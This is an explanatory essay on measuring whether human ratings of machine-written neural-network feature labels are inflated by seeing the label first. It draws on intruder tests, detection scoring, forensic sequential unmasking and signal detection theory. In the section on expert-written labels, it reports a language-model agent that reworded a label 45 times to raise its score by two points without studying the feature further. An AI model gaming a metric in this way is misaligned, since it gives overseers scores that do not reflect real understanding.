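A rater still forms a hypothesis, but a wrong one will often lead to a wrong answer. The random marks may let a rater find the intruder without knowing what the feature is about, for example if the marked words are verbs about lawsuits in four texts and "the" and "of" in the fifth.

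Suppose Anna and Ben see the "legal disputes" snippets about the landlord, the patent, the will and the hedge, along with "The bakery sold out of rye bread by noon". Anna may be thinking of lawsuits and Ben of disagreements in general, but both pick the bakery, so the score can't show whose description is better. A closer intruder, such as "The tenants signed a new lease", would be harder for Anna because it also concerns the law. Paulo and Belrose drew their intruders from texts for other features, and most of these were probably as unrelated to the other snippets as the bakery sentence is.

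Scores from this task partly predict how well labels perform. Across the 105 features, the human intruder scores had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing and 0.48 with detection, both carried out by a language model. Squaring these correlations shows that the intruder scores share 59% of their variation with fuzzing and 23% with detection. Intruder detection and fuzzing both use marked words and detection doesn't, which may explain part of the difference. In the earlier study by Paulo and colleagues, whose raters did see the labels, human judgments also matched fuzzing better than detection, so fuzzing's closer match doesn't seem to depend on people having read the label.

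The task needs many trials to score a single feature precisely. The human raters did 10 to 20 trials per feature, and with 15 trials, a score of 64% has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. This is precise enough to compare large groups of features but not to judge a single one. A language model can do more trials, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated at 0.83 with the human scores.

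Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different tenth. When four texts were among the strongest and one was among the weakest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. Weakly activating texts evidently often look different from strongly activating ones.

### Choosing between two images

Researchers working on image networks have a similar task. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it. Participants had to choose which of two new photographs activated the unit more. They were right 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs, and 82% of the time when the references were synthetic images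 generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Without reference images, participants were close to the 50% expected by chance.

The number of options affects these percentages. If people who don't know the answer guess at random, the share of trials on which they do know it is

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Task | Accuracy | Chance | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text intruder, all strengths | 64% | 20% | 55% |
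| Text intruder, strongest texts | 78% | 20% | 73% |
| Two images, photographs as references | 92% | 50% | 84% |
| Two images, synthetic references | 82% | 50% | 64% |

The image results come from very favourable conditions, because Borowski and colleagues took the photographs from the two extremes of each unit's activation range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the task on 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. With extreme photographs, people were right about 80% of the time. When the researchers repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy to understand in the original test were not necessarily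 easy in the harder one.

A rating task that hides the label can still give too favourable a picture of a feature because of how the examples were chosen.

Borowski and colleagues also found that experts did no better than lay people, so researchers can recruit raters from a large pool. When participants rated how intuitive the synthetic images seemed, their answers varied widely and averaged neutral, although the same images helped them choose correctly 82% of the time. Asking people how well they understand a unit may therefore not show how well they can predict it. The researchers were also often surprised that participants had found the right image. If people can recognise a pattern that nobody can name, a high score doesn't guarantee that a good label exists.

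A variant in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tests whether people can predict the effect of a change. Participants see two copies of an image with different areas covered and decide which copy still activates the unit strongly. They read only that a machine "favours" some images, so they don't need to know what an activation is. The study had 323 crowdworkers and more than 12,000 trials.

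Two-choice tasks are expensive at scale. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing the roughly 7,000 units of one older network would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

### Hiding the activation

Somebody has to read a label to test it. Oikarinen and colleagues show crowdworkers a label and 15 images and ask them to select the images that contain the concept. The workers don't know which images activate the neuron. The researchers then calculate the correlation between the workers' answers and the neuron's activation.

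Hiding each image's activation from raters removes an important cue. When raters know that every image on the screen activates the neuron, they know that each match counts in the label's favour and may look harder for one. When the activation is hidden, they have no more reason to see a lizard in one blurry photograph than in another. Oikarinen and colleagues adopted the method because ratings of the strongest examples measure only recall, rather than to reduce bias.

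Recall is the share of activating inputs that match the label, and precision is the share of inputs matching the label that activate the feature. The correlation treats the feature as either on or off. The earlier citrus feature was active on four fruits and inactive on six other items, and its four candidate labels score as follows.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
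| "lemons" | 25% | 100% | 0.41 |
| "citrus fruit" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| "fruit" | 100% | 57% | 0.53 |
| "food" | 100% | 44% | 0.27 |

A rater who sees only activating inputs can estimate the recall column, where "food" and "citrus fruit" have the same score. The correlation separates the two labels because it also includes the bread and cheese inputs, which don't activate the feature.

Most concepts are rare, which makes random sampling difficult. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, a random sample of 90 images will contain no lizard 91% of the time, and the correlation can't be estimated. Checking every image is too expensive, since having three people check all 50,000 images in the collection for one label would cost about $600 at $0.004 per answer.

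Oikarinen and colleagues solve this with importance sampling, which means picking informative inputs more often and then correcting for having done so. Their program favours images that strongly activate the neuron and that SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, thinks contain the concept. Each image then counts in proportion to

chance of being picked at random / chance of being picked by the program

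An image that was 20 times as likely to be picked as under random sampling counts one twentieth as much. On average, the estimate is the same as with random sampling, but it needs only about one thirtieth as many images.

Workers' mistakes are also a problem for rare concepts. In a pilot with clear concepts such as lizards, workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. If 50 of the 50,000 images showed a lizard, a worker who checked them all would correctly mark about 44 and wrongly mark about 6,500. The researchers therefore combine the answers for each image using Bayes' rule. If an image starts with a 1% chance of showing the concept, one "yes" raises the chance to 6%, two raise it to 31%, and three raise it to 75%. In their preferred version, they use SigLIP to set the starting chance for each image, which reduces the number of answers needed by another factor of five.

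Together, the two techniques cut the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720 for similar accuracy. The $720 covered 1,000 neuron-label pairs, with two workers checking 90 images for each pair.

The best of the five labelling methods had an average correlation of only 0.19, and the others were between 0.12 and 0.16, though workers' mistakes lower these figures. Two methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that such methods focus on the strongest examples and so produce labels that are too specific for the rest.

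SigLIP may introduce its own bias, because the winning method also used it to choose labels. If SigLIP wrongly detects a concept in certain images, the same error could both produce the label and help to confirm it. In one of the two networks, the winning method did gain more than any other when SigLIP supplied the starting chances. However, it also came first in both networks when every image had the same starting chance, so its first place doesn't depend on SigLIP's starting chances.

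Workers can still interpret a label too loosely or too literally. They may also come to expect matches, since the program tends to select images that probably contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues add that workers without specialist knowledge may favour simple labels. The method suits images better than text. In text, a feature may respond to one word in a particular context, so asking whether the concept is present may be the wrong question.

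### Predictions with a right answer

Detection and fuzzing use the label as a rule for making predictions. EleutherAI, the research group that introduced both methods in 2024, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" would be too broad and cause false alarms, while "'stop' after 'don't'" would be too narrow and miss the cases after "won't".

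In EleutherAI's version of detection, the scorer reads a label and predicts which of 70 texts activate the feature, seeing five texts at a time. Fifty of the texts activate it, five from each tenth of the activation range, and the other 20 are random texts that don't. In fuzzing, all 70 texts activate the feature and have words marked, but 20 of them have the wrong words marked. Language models usually do the scoring, but people can do the same tasks.

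A rater who trusts a wrong label gives it a high fit rating, but in a detection task, trusting the label leads to wrong predictions and a lower score.

A general tendency to say yes doesn't help a label either, as long as the score takes false alarms into account. Someone who says yes to everything would be right about 50 of the 70 texts, or 71%. EleutherAI therefore uses balanced accuracy:

(hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

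The hit rate is the share of activating texts that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the same share for the other texts. Suppose a rater starts saying yes to a fraction g of the texts they would otherwise have rejected, whether or not those texts activate the feature. The new score is

0.5 + (1 − g) × (old score − 0.5)

so saying yes too often pulls the score towards 50%.

| Rater | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
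|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 85% |
| Says yes to 30% of the texts they would have rejected | 86% | 37% | 74.5% |
| Always says yes | 100% | 100% | 50% |

But label-first bias mostly affects how raters judge ambiguous texts, and random inactive texts are rarely ambiguous. Anna would accept seven of the eight "legal disputes" snippets, including the hedge and the pay offer, while a strict reader would accept only the five that mention the law. Neither would accept a random inactive text such as a cake recipe, so Anna's generous reading raises her hit rate without causing any false alarms.

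The result changes if the inactive texts are near misses, such as "The tenants signed a new lease". Suppose Anna accepts half of these and the strict reader accepts none.

| Inactive texts | Strict reader | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Random texts | 81% | 94% |
| Near misses | 81% | 69% |

The rater's generosity raises the label's score by 12.5 points when the wrong options are random texts and lowers it by the same amount when they are near misses. A task with a right answer therefore protects against inflated scores only if some of the wrong options are near misses. EleutherAI recognised that random texts are a weak test of precision and experimented with texts from similar features. It also had a language model write new texts to fit each label, and for many labels these texts did not activate the feature.

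The forced choice between two similar texts in *SAEExplainer* also avoids the problem, because raters can't say yes to both.

Including weakly activating texts also makes a test harder. *SAE-Audit* (2026) uses SAE features to check predictions about clinical trials. Only 25% of the features passed a test that included passages on which they were weakly active, compared with 7% of single neurons and 4% of random directions.

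In a similar task in *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators each studied the activating examples for 30 features, wrote their own description of each feature, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it. Each person made 450 predictions. Their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, and the correlation between the human and model scores averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86.

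The annotators never saw a machine-written label, so the study can't show how one would have affected them. It does show that people can make checkable predictions from their own descriptions. The high agreement is probably due in part to easy texts. In the sample prompt for a feature about round shapes, the texts include a list of Asian countries and a remark about traders' mindsets, both clearly unrelated to shape. Another text is harder to judge because it mentions the "eleventh round" of a sports competition. Jin and colleagues don't report hits and false alarms separately, so readers can't tell whether the annotators said yes too readily.

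### Showing the label late

In label-after rating, raters still rate how well the label fits, but they see the label later. Forensic science has a more developed version of this method because its examiners face the same problem. An examiner comparing a smudged crime-scene fingerprint with a suspect's clear one may start to see the suspect's details in the smudge.

*Biased and Biasing* describes how the FBI's laboratory, after wrongly identifying a man named Mayfield, moved towards a fixed order of work in which the examiner studies the evidence before anything about the suspect. An official review had found that circular reasoning played a role in the mistake. In *Sequential Unmasking*, an early protocol for DNA, the analyst decides which genetic variants are in the crime-scene sample and how many people contributed to it, and documents this interpretation before comparing it with anyone's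 profile. A case manager holds back information the analyst doesn't need.

Linear sequential unmasking adds rules for revising a judgment. Examiners state how confident they are in their first analysis. They may revise it after seeing the suspect's material, but they must document the change, and a tentative judgment is easier to revise than a confident one. A later version also covers other kinds of information. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information.

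Applied to a network feature, the procedure would look like this:

1. The rater sees examples from the whole activation range, along with some inactive inputs.
2. The rater writes a description and states how confident they are in it. The system saves both.
3. The system shows the proposed label, and the rater scores its fit.
4. The rater may revise the description and gives a reason. The system keeps both versions.
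5. Only then does the system show automated scores or other people's ratings.

The list of words a feature promotes can be as suggestive as a label, so it should probably come after the description and before the label.

The rule about revisions is useful because raters overlook some patterns. Suppose Ben writes "everyday objects, not sure" and then sees the label "plural nouns". He should be free to look again, see that every active word is plural and accept the label. The record would show that the label prompted the change, and a second rater could check whether the new reading fits the active words.

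*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* gives good evidence for the bias this procedure is meant to prevent. In its experiment, people compared a criminal's face with three possible matches. They thought a face looked more similar if they believed the software had given it a high score or the person had committed similar crimes, although the researchers had assigned this information at random. All the candidates were presumably innocent, yet 74% of participants identified one of them as the criminal when they saw software scores, and 57% did when they saw criminal histories.

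Evidence that the remedy works is much thinner, and no published trial seems to compare examiners who follow linear sequential unmasking with examiners who don't. The closest support comes from studies such as the one of veterinary radiologists, in which answering first weakened the influence of an AI's flags. Feature raters would at least be easier to shield than detectives. *Decision-making at the crime scene* notes that colleagues start briefing investigators almost as soon as they arrive, but a rating interface can withhold the label.

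Label-after rating still ends in a subjective score. A rater can read the label generously in step 3, or mark it down for differing from their own description. The task also takes longer than a plain fit rating because the rater has to write a description.

### When experts write their own labels

If people described features as well as machines do, researchers could use human descriptions as the standard and worry less about proposed labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared human and machine labels for 27 features. Interpretability researchers wrote labels using Neuronpedia, where they could try their own prompts and amplify a feature to see its effect. The other labels came from Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, and from a language-model agent that could run its own experiments. A language model then scored all the labels.

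| Average score | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding (similarity of label and texts) | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| All three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. This exaggerates the gap, because the 58% is for detection alone and the other two figures are averages of all three scores. The experts averaged 68% across all three scores, but they still had the best label for only one of the 27 features.

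Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute the experts' lower scores mostly to the scoring, rather than to patterns that the machines found and the experts missed. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase was active, and it scored 59%. Another expert label scored 30.5%, although it had proved accurate in manual tests. An uninformative label should score about 50%, so 30.5% suggests that the scorer misapplied the description.

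The comparison is therefore weak evidence that people overlook patterns. The raters in *Sparse Feature Circuits* are better evidence, because they tended to miss grammatical patterns. Parkhamchuk and Payne do show that tasks with a right answer can favour labels that are easy for the scorer to apply. Their agent once reworded a label 45 times to gain two percentage points, without investigating the feature further.

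Detection also misses problems that a person would notice. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 of Delphi's labels by hand and rejected 19. Seven of those described a feature's inputs, although the feature is better explained by what it makes the model write. For one such feature, Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5% on detection, while an expert's label about the words that come next scored 55%.

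### Combining a task with a label and one without

Intruder detection tests the feature and detection tests the label, so using both on the same feature helps show whether a problem lies in the feature or in its label. The inactive texts in the detection task should include some that almost fit the label, so that reading the label loosely doesn't raise the score.

| | Label predicts activation well | Label predicts activation badly |
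|---|---|---|
| Raters find the intruder | The feature is clear and the label works | The feature is clear, but the label is wrong, too broad or too narrow |
| Raters don't find the intruder | The label describes a pattern that raters overlooked | The feature is noisy, or its pattern is hard to see |

If the inactive texts were random, the citrus feature labelled "fruit" would probably be in the top left, because the label would rarely cause a false alarm. If they included texts about apples and pears, the feature would move to the top right. A feature for plural nouns might be in the bottom left, since raters looking for a shared topic would not find one but could make good predictions after reading the label.

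## How can an experiment measure the inflation?

An experiment can't measure inflation by comparing ratings from a group that sees the label before the examples with ratings from a group that sees no label. Raters who have never seen the label can't rate its fit. They can only judge whether the feature has a clear meaning, and a clear feature can have a bad label.

### Getting comparable ratings

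Label-after rating is one solution. Both groups rate the same label against the same examples, but one reads the label before the examples and the other reads it after. However, label-after raters also write a description, which may make them read more carefully. A third group could read the examples and then the label without writing anything. If its ratings matched those of the label-first group, the writing would matter more than the order.

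The other solution is to have label-free raters write descriptions and a judge compare each one with the proposed label, without knowing which is which. Berzak and colleagues used such judges for grammatical annotation, choosing a judge at random for each sentence and shuffling the competing answers.

For features, the judge could decide whether the two descriptions refer to the same pattern. Label-first raters would also write descriptions. If their descriptions resembled the proposed label more than label-free raters' descriptions did, even when the label was wrong, the label must have influenced what they saw.

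The judge has the difficult task of deciding whether Ben's "people on opposite sides of a disagreement" overlaps enough with "legal disputes" to count as a match. Seeing the snippets would help, but the judge would have to read them before the descriptions to avoid becoming another label-first rater. Label-after rating is the better main measure because it produces the kind of rating researchers use.

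### Why a higher rating need not be a bias

Suppose the label-first group gives higher ratings. The label may have helped them see a real pattern, or it may have given them a good reason to change their minds. Bayes' rule gives the weight that a label deserves as evidence:

odds after seeing the label = odds before × (chance of this label if it is right / chance of this label if it is wrong)

Suppose that after reading the snippets, Anna is undecided between "legal disputes" and "disagreements in general". The model that wrote the label was given more examples than she was. It would write "legal disputes" for 80% of features that track legal disputes and for 40% of those that track disagreements in general. The label is therefore twice as likely if the feature tracks legal disputes, so Anna should now favour that reading by 2 to 1. Raising her confidence from 50% to 67% is reasonable, but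 raising it to 90% would give the label too much weight.

An experiment can remove raters' reason to believe a label just because it is shown. The researchers randomly choose whether to show each feature with a right or a wrong label, and they tell the raters that half the labels are wrong.

Both groups also have the same information by the time they answer. Bayes' rule multiplies the pieces of evidence together, so their order wouldn't change an ideal reasoner's rating. But real raters have limited attention, and an early label could help them notice a real pattern, such as every active word being plural, or lead them to imagine one that isn't there, such as a lawsuit over a hedge. The experiment has to measure separately whether an early label makes raters better at telling right labels from wrong ones and whether it makes them say yes more often.

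### Crossing order with right and wrong labels

This requires four conditions:

| | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Label-first | Do raters recognise the fit? | Do raters accept the misfit? |
| Label-after | Do raters recognise the fit? | Do raters accept the misfit? |

Norman and colleagues explain why an experiment needs wrong suggestions. In four of five earlier radiology studies they review, doctors found more abnormalities when they had a patient's history or a tentative diagnosis, sometimes with slightly more false alarms. But the information always agreed with the final diagnosis, so the studies could not show whether doctors saw more in the X-ray or added the information to an unchanged reading of it. Norman and colleagues therefore paired the same ambiguous X-rays with both true and misleading notes.

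Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, also varied the order. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. One group saw a fictitious AI's verdict before judging, and the other group judged first. The AI's verdict was wrong in one of the three cases.

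| Share of people who judged accurately | AI's verdict first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| The case where the AI was wrong | 37% | 66% |
| Both cases where the AI was right | 63% | 35% |

If the AI had always been right, the study would have suggested that seeing its verdict first improves judgment. In a second experiment, 260 people rated guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases. Seeing a wrong verdict first moved the average rating 9 or 10 points towards it. Seeing a correct verdict first moved ratings by only 2 to 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

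Everyone in these experiments read the witness statements before the verdict, so neither group matches a label-first rater. The people who judged first also hadn't seen the verdict when they gave the answers in the table. Once they saw the wrong verdict and had to confirm or change it, only 43% were accurate, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step. That difference was no longer significant. In the second experiment, the figures were 31% and 30%. A feature experiment should therefore compare the ratings both groups give after seeing the label, since Ben's first impression might differ greatly from Anna's rating even if his final rating doesn't.

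### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a rater can tell right labels from wrong ones and how readily the rater accepts labels in general. *Signal Detection Theory*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, calls these discriminability and response bias. The theory assumes that each label gives the rater an impression of fit, which varies but is usually stronger for right labels. The rater accepts the label if the impression exceeds a threshold.

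Let H be the share of right labels that raters accept and F the share of wrong labels that they accept. The usual formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026), are

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity d' is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions that right and wrong labels make. It is zero for a rater who can't tell right labels from wrong ones. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means the rater accepts labels readily. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* applies the same approach to judgments of whether sentences are acceptable, and describes a reluctance to reject sentences as a "yes" bias.

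Here is an invented result for feature labels:

| | Right labels accepted (H) | Wrong labels accepted (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-first | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Label-after | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

Reading the label first makes these raters accept more labels, both correct and wrong, without making them better at telling the two apart. The 20-point rise in F is the best direct sign of inflation, because a wrong label doesn't have a real fit for raters to discover. Part of the 10-point rise in H could be legitimate, since reading a correct label first may help raters see that it fits.

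Suppose that 70% of the labels in a real project are right. Label-first raters would accept 75% of all labels, and 16% of those they accepted would be wrong. Label-after raters would accept 62%, and 10% of those would be wrong. The label-first total is closer to the true 70%, but only because wrong acceptances offset wrong rejections, so researchers can't judge a procedure by its overall acceptance rate.

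A negative c isn't always a mistake either. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply these measures to people who receive advice from an AI, with H as the rate of following correct advice and F as the rate of following wrong advice. They show that a readiness to accept advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person. In the simple model used here, the best criterion is

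c = ln(share of wrong labels / share of right labels) / d'

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the label-first raters in the example, a c of −0.51 would be ideal if about 69% of the labels were right. They might have brought this expectation from earlier projects. Both groups therefore need the same share of wrong labels and the same information about it. In *Adding noise can reduce response biases in addition to improving perceptual performance*, the researchers created a response bias in a letter-recognition task simply by making 80% of the letters consonants or 80% vowels. The warning that half the labels are wrong has a cost, since it may make raters more suspicious than they are in ordinary work and so hide some of the inflation.

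Label-after raters may have the opposite bias. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a d' of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, and the positive c means that people were reluctant to change their minds. If half the labels are right, the ideal c is 0, so the experiment can show which group of raters is further from it.

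The X-ray results described earlier show that a suggestion can also reduce sensitivity. With H as the average share of signs reported on ambiguous films from children with bronchiolitis, and F as the share on films from healthy children, d' was 0.67 when the accompanying note described a healthy child and 0.12 when it suggested the disease. These figures are rough because not every sick child shows every sign and only four radiologists took part.

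A change in c doesn't show whether the label changed how the rater read the snippets or only how the rater scored them. Witt, Taylor and colleagues criticise the common assumption that a real change in perception must change d' in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. If an early label made every ambiguous snippet look like a match, whether or not the label was right, H and F could both rise while d' stayed the same, even though the rater was reading the snippets differently. To separate anchoring from confirmation bias, the experiment could ask for a judgment of each snippet as well as an overall score, because only confirmation bias should change the judgments of snippets.

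The formulas fail when a rater accepts every right label or no wrong ones, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of trials. A rater who accepts all 20 right labels then gets an H of 20.5/21, or 0.976.

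### Choosing wrong labels

The choice of wrong labels could decide the result. For the "legal disputes" feature, the options might look like this:

| Type of wrong label | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | "names of musical instruments" | Whether raters are paying attention |
| Near neighbour | "police investigations" | Whether raters accept a related but mistaken topic |
| Too broad | "formal or serious situations" | Whether raters notice that a label covers much more than the feature |

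Almost everyone will reject the label about musical instruments in either order. If F is 2% in both groups, the experiment shows only that reading order doesn't make people accept nonsense. Reading order could still affect how they judge more plausible labels. Random labels help identify raters who aren't reading, but near neighbours and broad labels are closer to the mistakes that a labelling model makes.

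In *Producing Biased Diagnoses With Unambiguous Stimuli*, Hannah and Brooks (2006) show how much a partial match matters. They taught people to recognise four imaginary animals by their tails, bodies and legs. Each test animal had two features of one species and one of another. Before people classified an animal, the researchers asked how likely it was to belong to either the correct species or the one with the single matching feature.

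Among the 42 participants who described their strategy as a list of features, the misleading question raised the share of wrong choices by 13.5 percentage points when the odd feature looked exactly as it had during training, but by only about 5.5 points when the researchers had tilted it slightly. The drawings were clear, and participants had learned the species almost perfectly.

Raters of features are likewise drawn to partial matches. More of them will find the label "police investigations" plausible if one of the snippets mentions a detective. The researchers must confirm that such a label is still wrong by checking that it predicts the feature's activity poorly. A good way to find such labels is to pair similar features and swap their labels. Every label then appears once as the right answer and once as the wrong one, so right and wrong labels don't differ in length, style or vagueness.

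Accepting a broad label, such as "fruit" for the citrus feature, counts as a mistake only if the experiment also shows raters examples that don't activate the feature, such as apples and pears. Researchers should report F separately for each type of wrong label, since an average would depend on the mix of types they chose.

### Establishing that a label is right

Human approval is a poor standard for deciding which labels are right, because the person who approves them could have the same bias as the raters.

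The safest standard is a planted feature, which the researchers build themselves. They could write a program that is active only on words for citrus fruit, and show raters its activating examples as if they came from an ordinary network. The correct label is then known to be "citrus fruit", and "fruit" is too broad. The researchers can add exceptions or weakly related words to make the pattern less clear. Planted features are likely to be tidier than real ones even then, so they can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in practice.

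To test their rating method, Oikarinen and colleagues used real neurons and a large collection of images whose categories were already known. They labelled each neuron with the category whose presence correlated best with its activity across the whole collection, which meant nobody had to judge whether the label fitted. The best available category might still describe the neuron poorly, so an experiment on inflation would also need to set a minimum correlation.

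For text, researchers can test how well each label predicts the feature's activity on held-out texts, including some near misses, that neither the label-writer nor the raters will see. A label might count as right if its predictions are at least 90% accurate and as wrong if they are less than 60% accurate. Researchers would exclude labels that score in between from the main analysis.

This method tends to select easy features. If a label predicts activity almost perfectly, the feature probably has a clear pattern, and reading order matters least for such features. The experiment could then find little inflation because it left out the features where inflation occurs. Norman and colleagues used disagreements from their experiment without notes to help identify ambiguous films. Feature researchers could run a pilot without labels, then include equal numbers of features that received similar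 descriptions and features that received differing ones.

### When one rater works in both orders

Some raters accept more labels than others, but much of that difference cancels out if each rater works in both orders. Each rater should see a feature only once, because they can't forget a label they have already read. Half the raters could see features 1–20 label-first and features 21–40 label-after, while the other half do the reverse, so that each feature appears in both orders.

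Someone who has just written 20 descriptions may still form one silently when the label comes first, which would shrink the difference between the two orders. Researchers can put each order in its own block, randomise which block comes first, and check whether the first blocks alone give the same result. If they don't, assigning each rater to a single order is safer, although it takes more people.

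Trust may also carry over from one block to the next. In the video-search study described earlier, people who first saw the tool's strengths trusted it too much. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* found no such effect among doctors who received either correct suggestions followed by incorrect ones or the reverse, but with only 38 participants, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Mixing right and wrong labels from the start in both blocks avoids the problem.

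Hannah and Brooks give another reason to vary the suggestion within each person. They argue that comparing people who get suggestions with people who don't can mislead, because a wrong suggestion may both attract people to the wrong answer and confuse them into choosing something else. Comparing right with wrong suggestions in the same person avoids some of this, and can show large shifts. Hannah and Brooks report that LeBlanc, Norman and Brooks (2001) had medical students and residents consider a diagnosis first, which shifted the probability that they accepted it by 20% to 70%. The effect of order alone should be smaller, since both groups of feature raters eventually see the same label.

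### How many judgments are needed

Suppose raters accept 70% of some set of labels in one order and 80% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2] / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290 judgments.

This assumes that all the judgments are independent, but judgments by the same person tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If it is 0.1 and each rater gives 20 judgments, the required number grows by a factor of

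1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

to about 840 judgments, or 42 raters per group. If the same people also judge 20 labels of the other kind, the whole experiment takes 84 raters and 3,360 judgments. Asking for more judgments from each person helps surprisingly little. With 100 judgments per rater instead of 20, each group would still need about 32 raters.

Smaller effects take many more judgments to detect. The two groups of veterinary radiologists reported 71% and 65% of flagged findings, and detecting a gap like that would take about 945 independent judgments per group.

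Careless answers shrink the measured difference between groups, so the experiment needs more judgments. Suppose one group would otherwise accept 70% of labels and the other 80%, but raters in both groups give the opposite answer 13% of the time, the error rate of the crowdworkers tested by Oikarinen and colleagues. The observed rates would then be about 65% and 72%, and the experiment would need about 610 independent judgments per group instead of 290.

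A change in the criterion is far easier to detect than a change in sensitivity. In the invented example, about 64 independent judgments in each of the four conditions would be enough to detect the shift in c from 0 to −0.51, but detecting the fall in d' from 1.68 to 1.53 would take roughly 3,000 per condition.

With 290 per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the change in d' would run from about −0.49 to 0.19. The researchers could rule out a large improvement in discrimination, but they couldn't conclude that it had got worse. They should report this interval, because a non-significant difference in d' would not show that the two orders are equally good.

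### A model with rater and feature effects

The calculation above treats raters as the only source of similarity, but judgments of the same feature are also alike. Some features are easy for everyone, and some wrong labels fool almost everyone. A mixed model handles both:

z(probability of accepting the label) = b₀ + b₁ × order + b₂ × label + b₃ × order × label + rater effect + feature effect

Order is +½ for label-first and −½ for label-after, and label is +½ for right and −½ for wrong. The coefficients then correspond to the signal detection measures:

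| Coefficient | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Average readiness to accept (−c) | 0.26 |
| b₁ | How much more readily raters accept when the label comes first | 0.51 |
| b₂ | Average sensitivity (d') | 1.61 |
| b₃ | Change in sensitivity when the label comes first | −0.15 |

The example's values ignore differences among raters and among features. The rater effect accounts for people who are generally lenient or strict, and the feature effect accounts for features whose labels are generally easy to accept.

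The model should also let the effects of order and of correct labels vary by person and by feature, as far as the data allow. Otherwise, a few features with large order effects could make the average effect look more certain than it is. For the same reason, 840 judgments of only five features would be a weak experiment, however many people took part.

For a four-point fit rating, the same model can have three thresholds instead of one. The researchers could also report the average rating of wrong labels in each order. The difference between these averages gives the inflation for those labels in points on the scale.

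### Interpreting the result

The next table compares four possible results for label-first raters with one result for label-after raters, who accept 80% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones. All the numbers are invented.

| Label-first result | H | F | d' | c | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates rise | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 | Inflation |
| Only H rises | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | Real help |
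| H falls and F hardly changes | 65% | 15% | 1.42 | 0.33 | Literal search |
| Neither rate changes | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | No effect |

The criterion, c, is lower in both the first and second rows, so a lower c alone does not show inflation. Acceptance of wrong labels also has to rise. The case for inflation would be stronger if that rise occurred mainly with ambiguous features and broad labels, as expected from the psychological evidence.

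A label would really help raters if it directed their attention to something in the examples. In the medical study *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*, students and experts gained about 20% in diagnostic accuracy when the researchers described a patient's key sign in words, although it was clearly visible in the photograph. For network features, the gain should be largest for patterns that people tend to overlook, such as plural nouns. If label-first raters recognised more of these patterns without accepting more wrong labels, hiding the label would make ratings worse.

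The experiment can test for literal search through its choice of examples. For the label "missing", one set could contain the word and another only paraphrases such as "citation omitted". If label-first raters are searching literally, they should do well on the first set and reject the label too often on the second. If they were equally strict on both, a contrast effect or a general distrust of proposed labels would be a better explanation.

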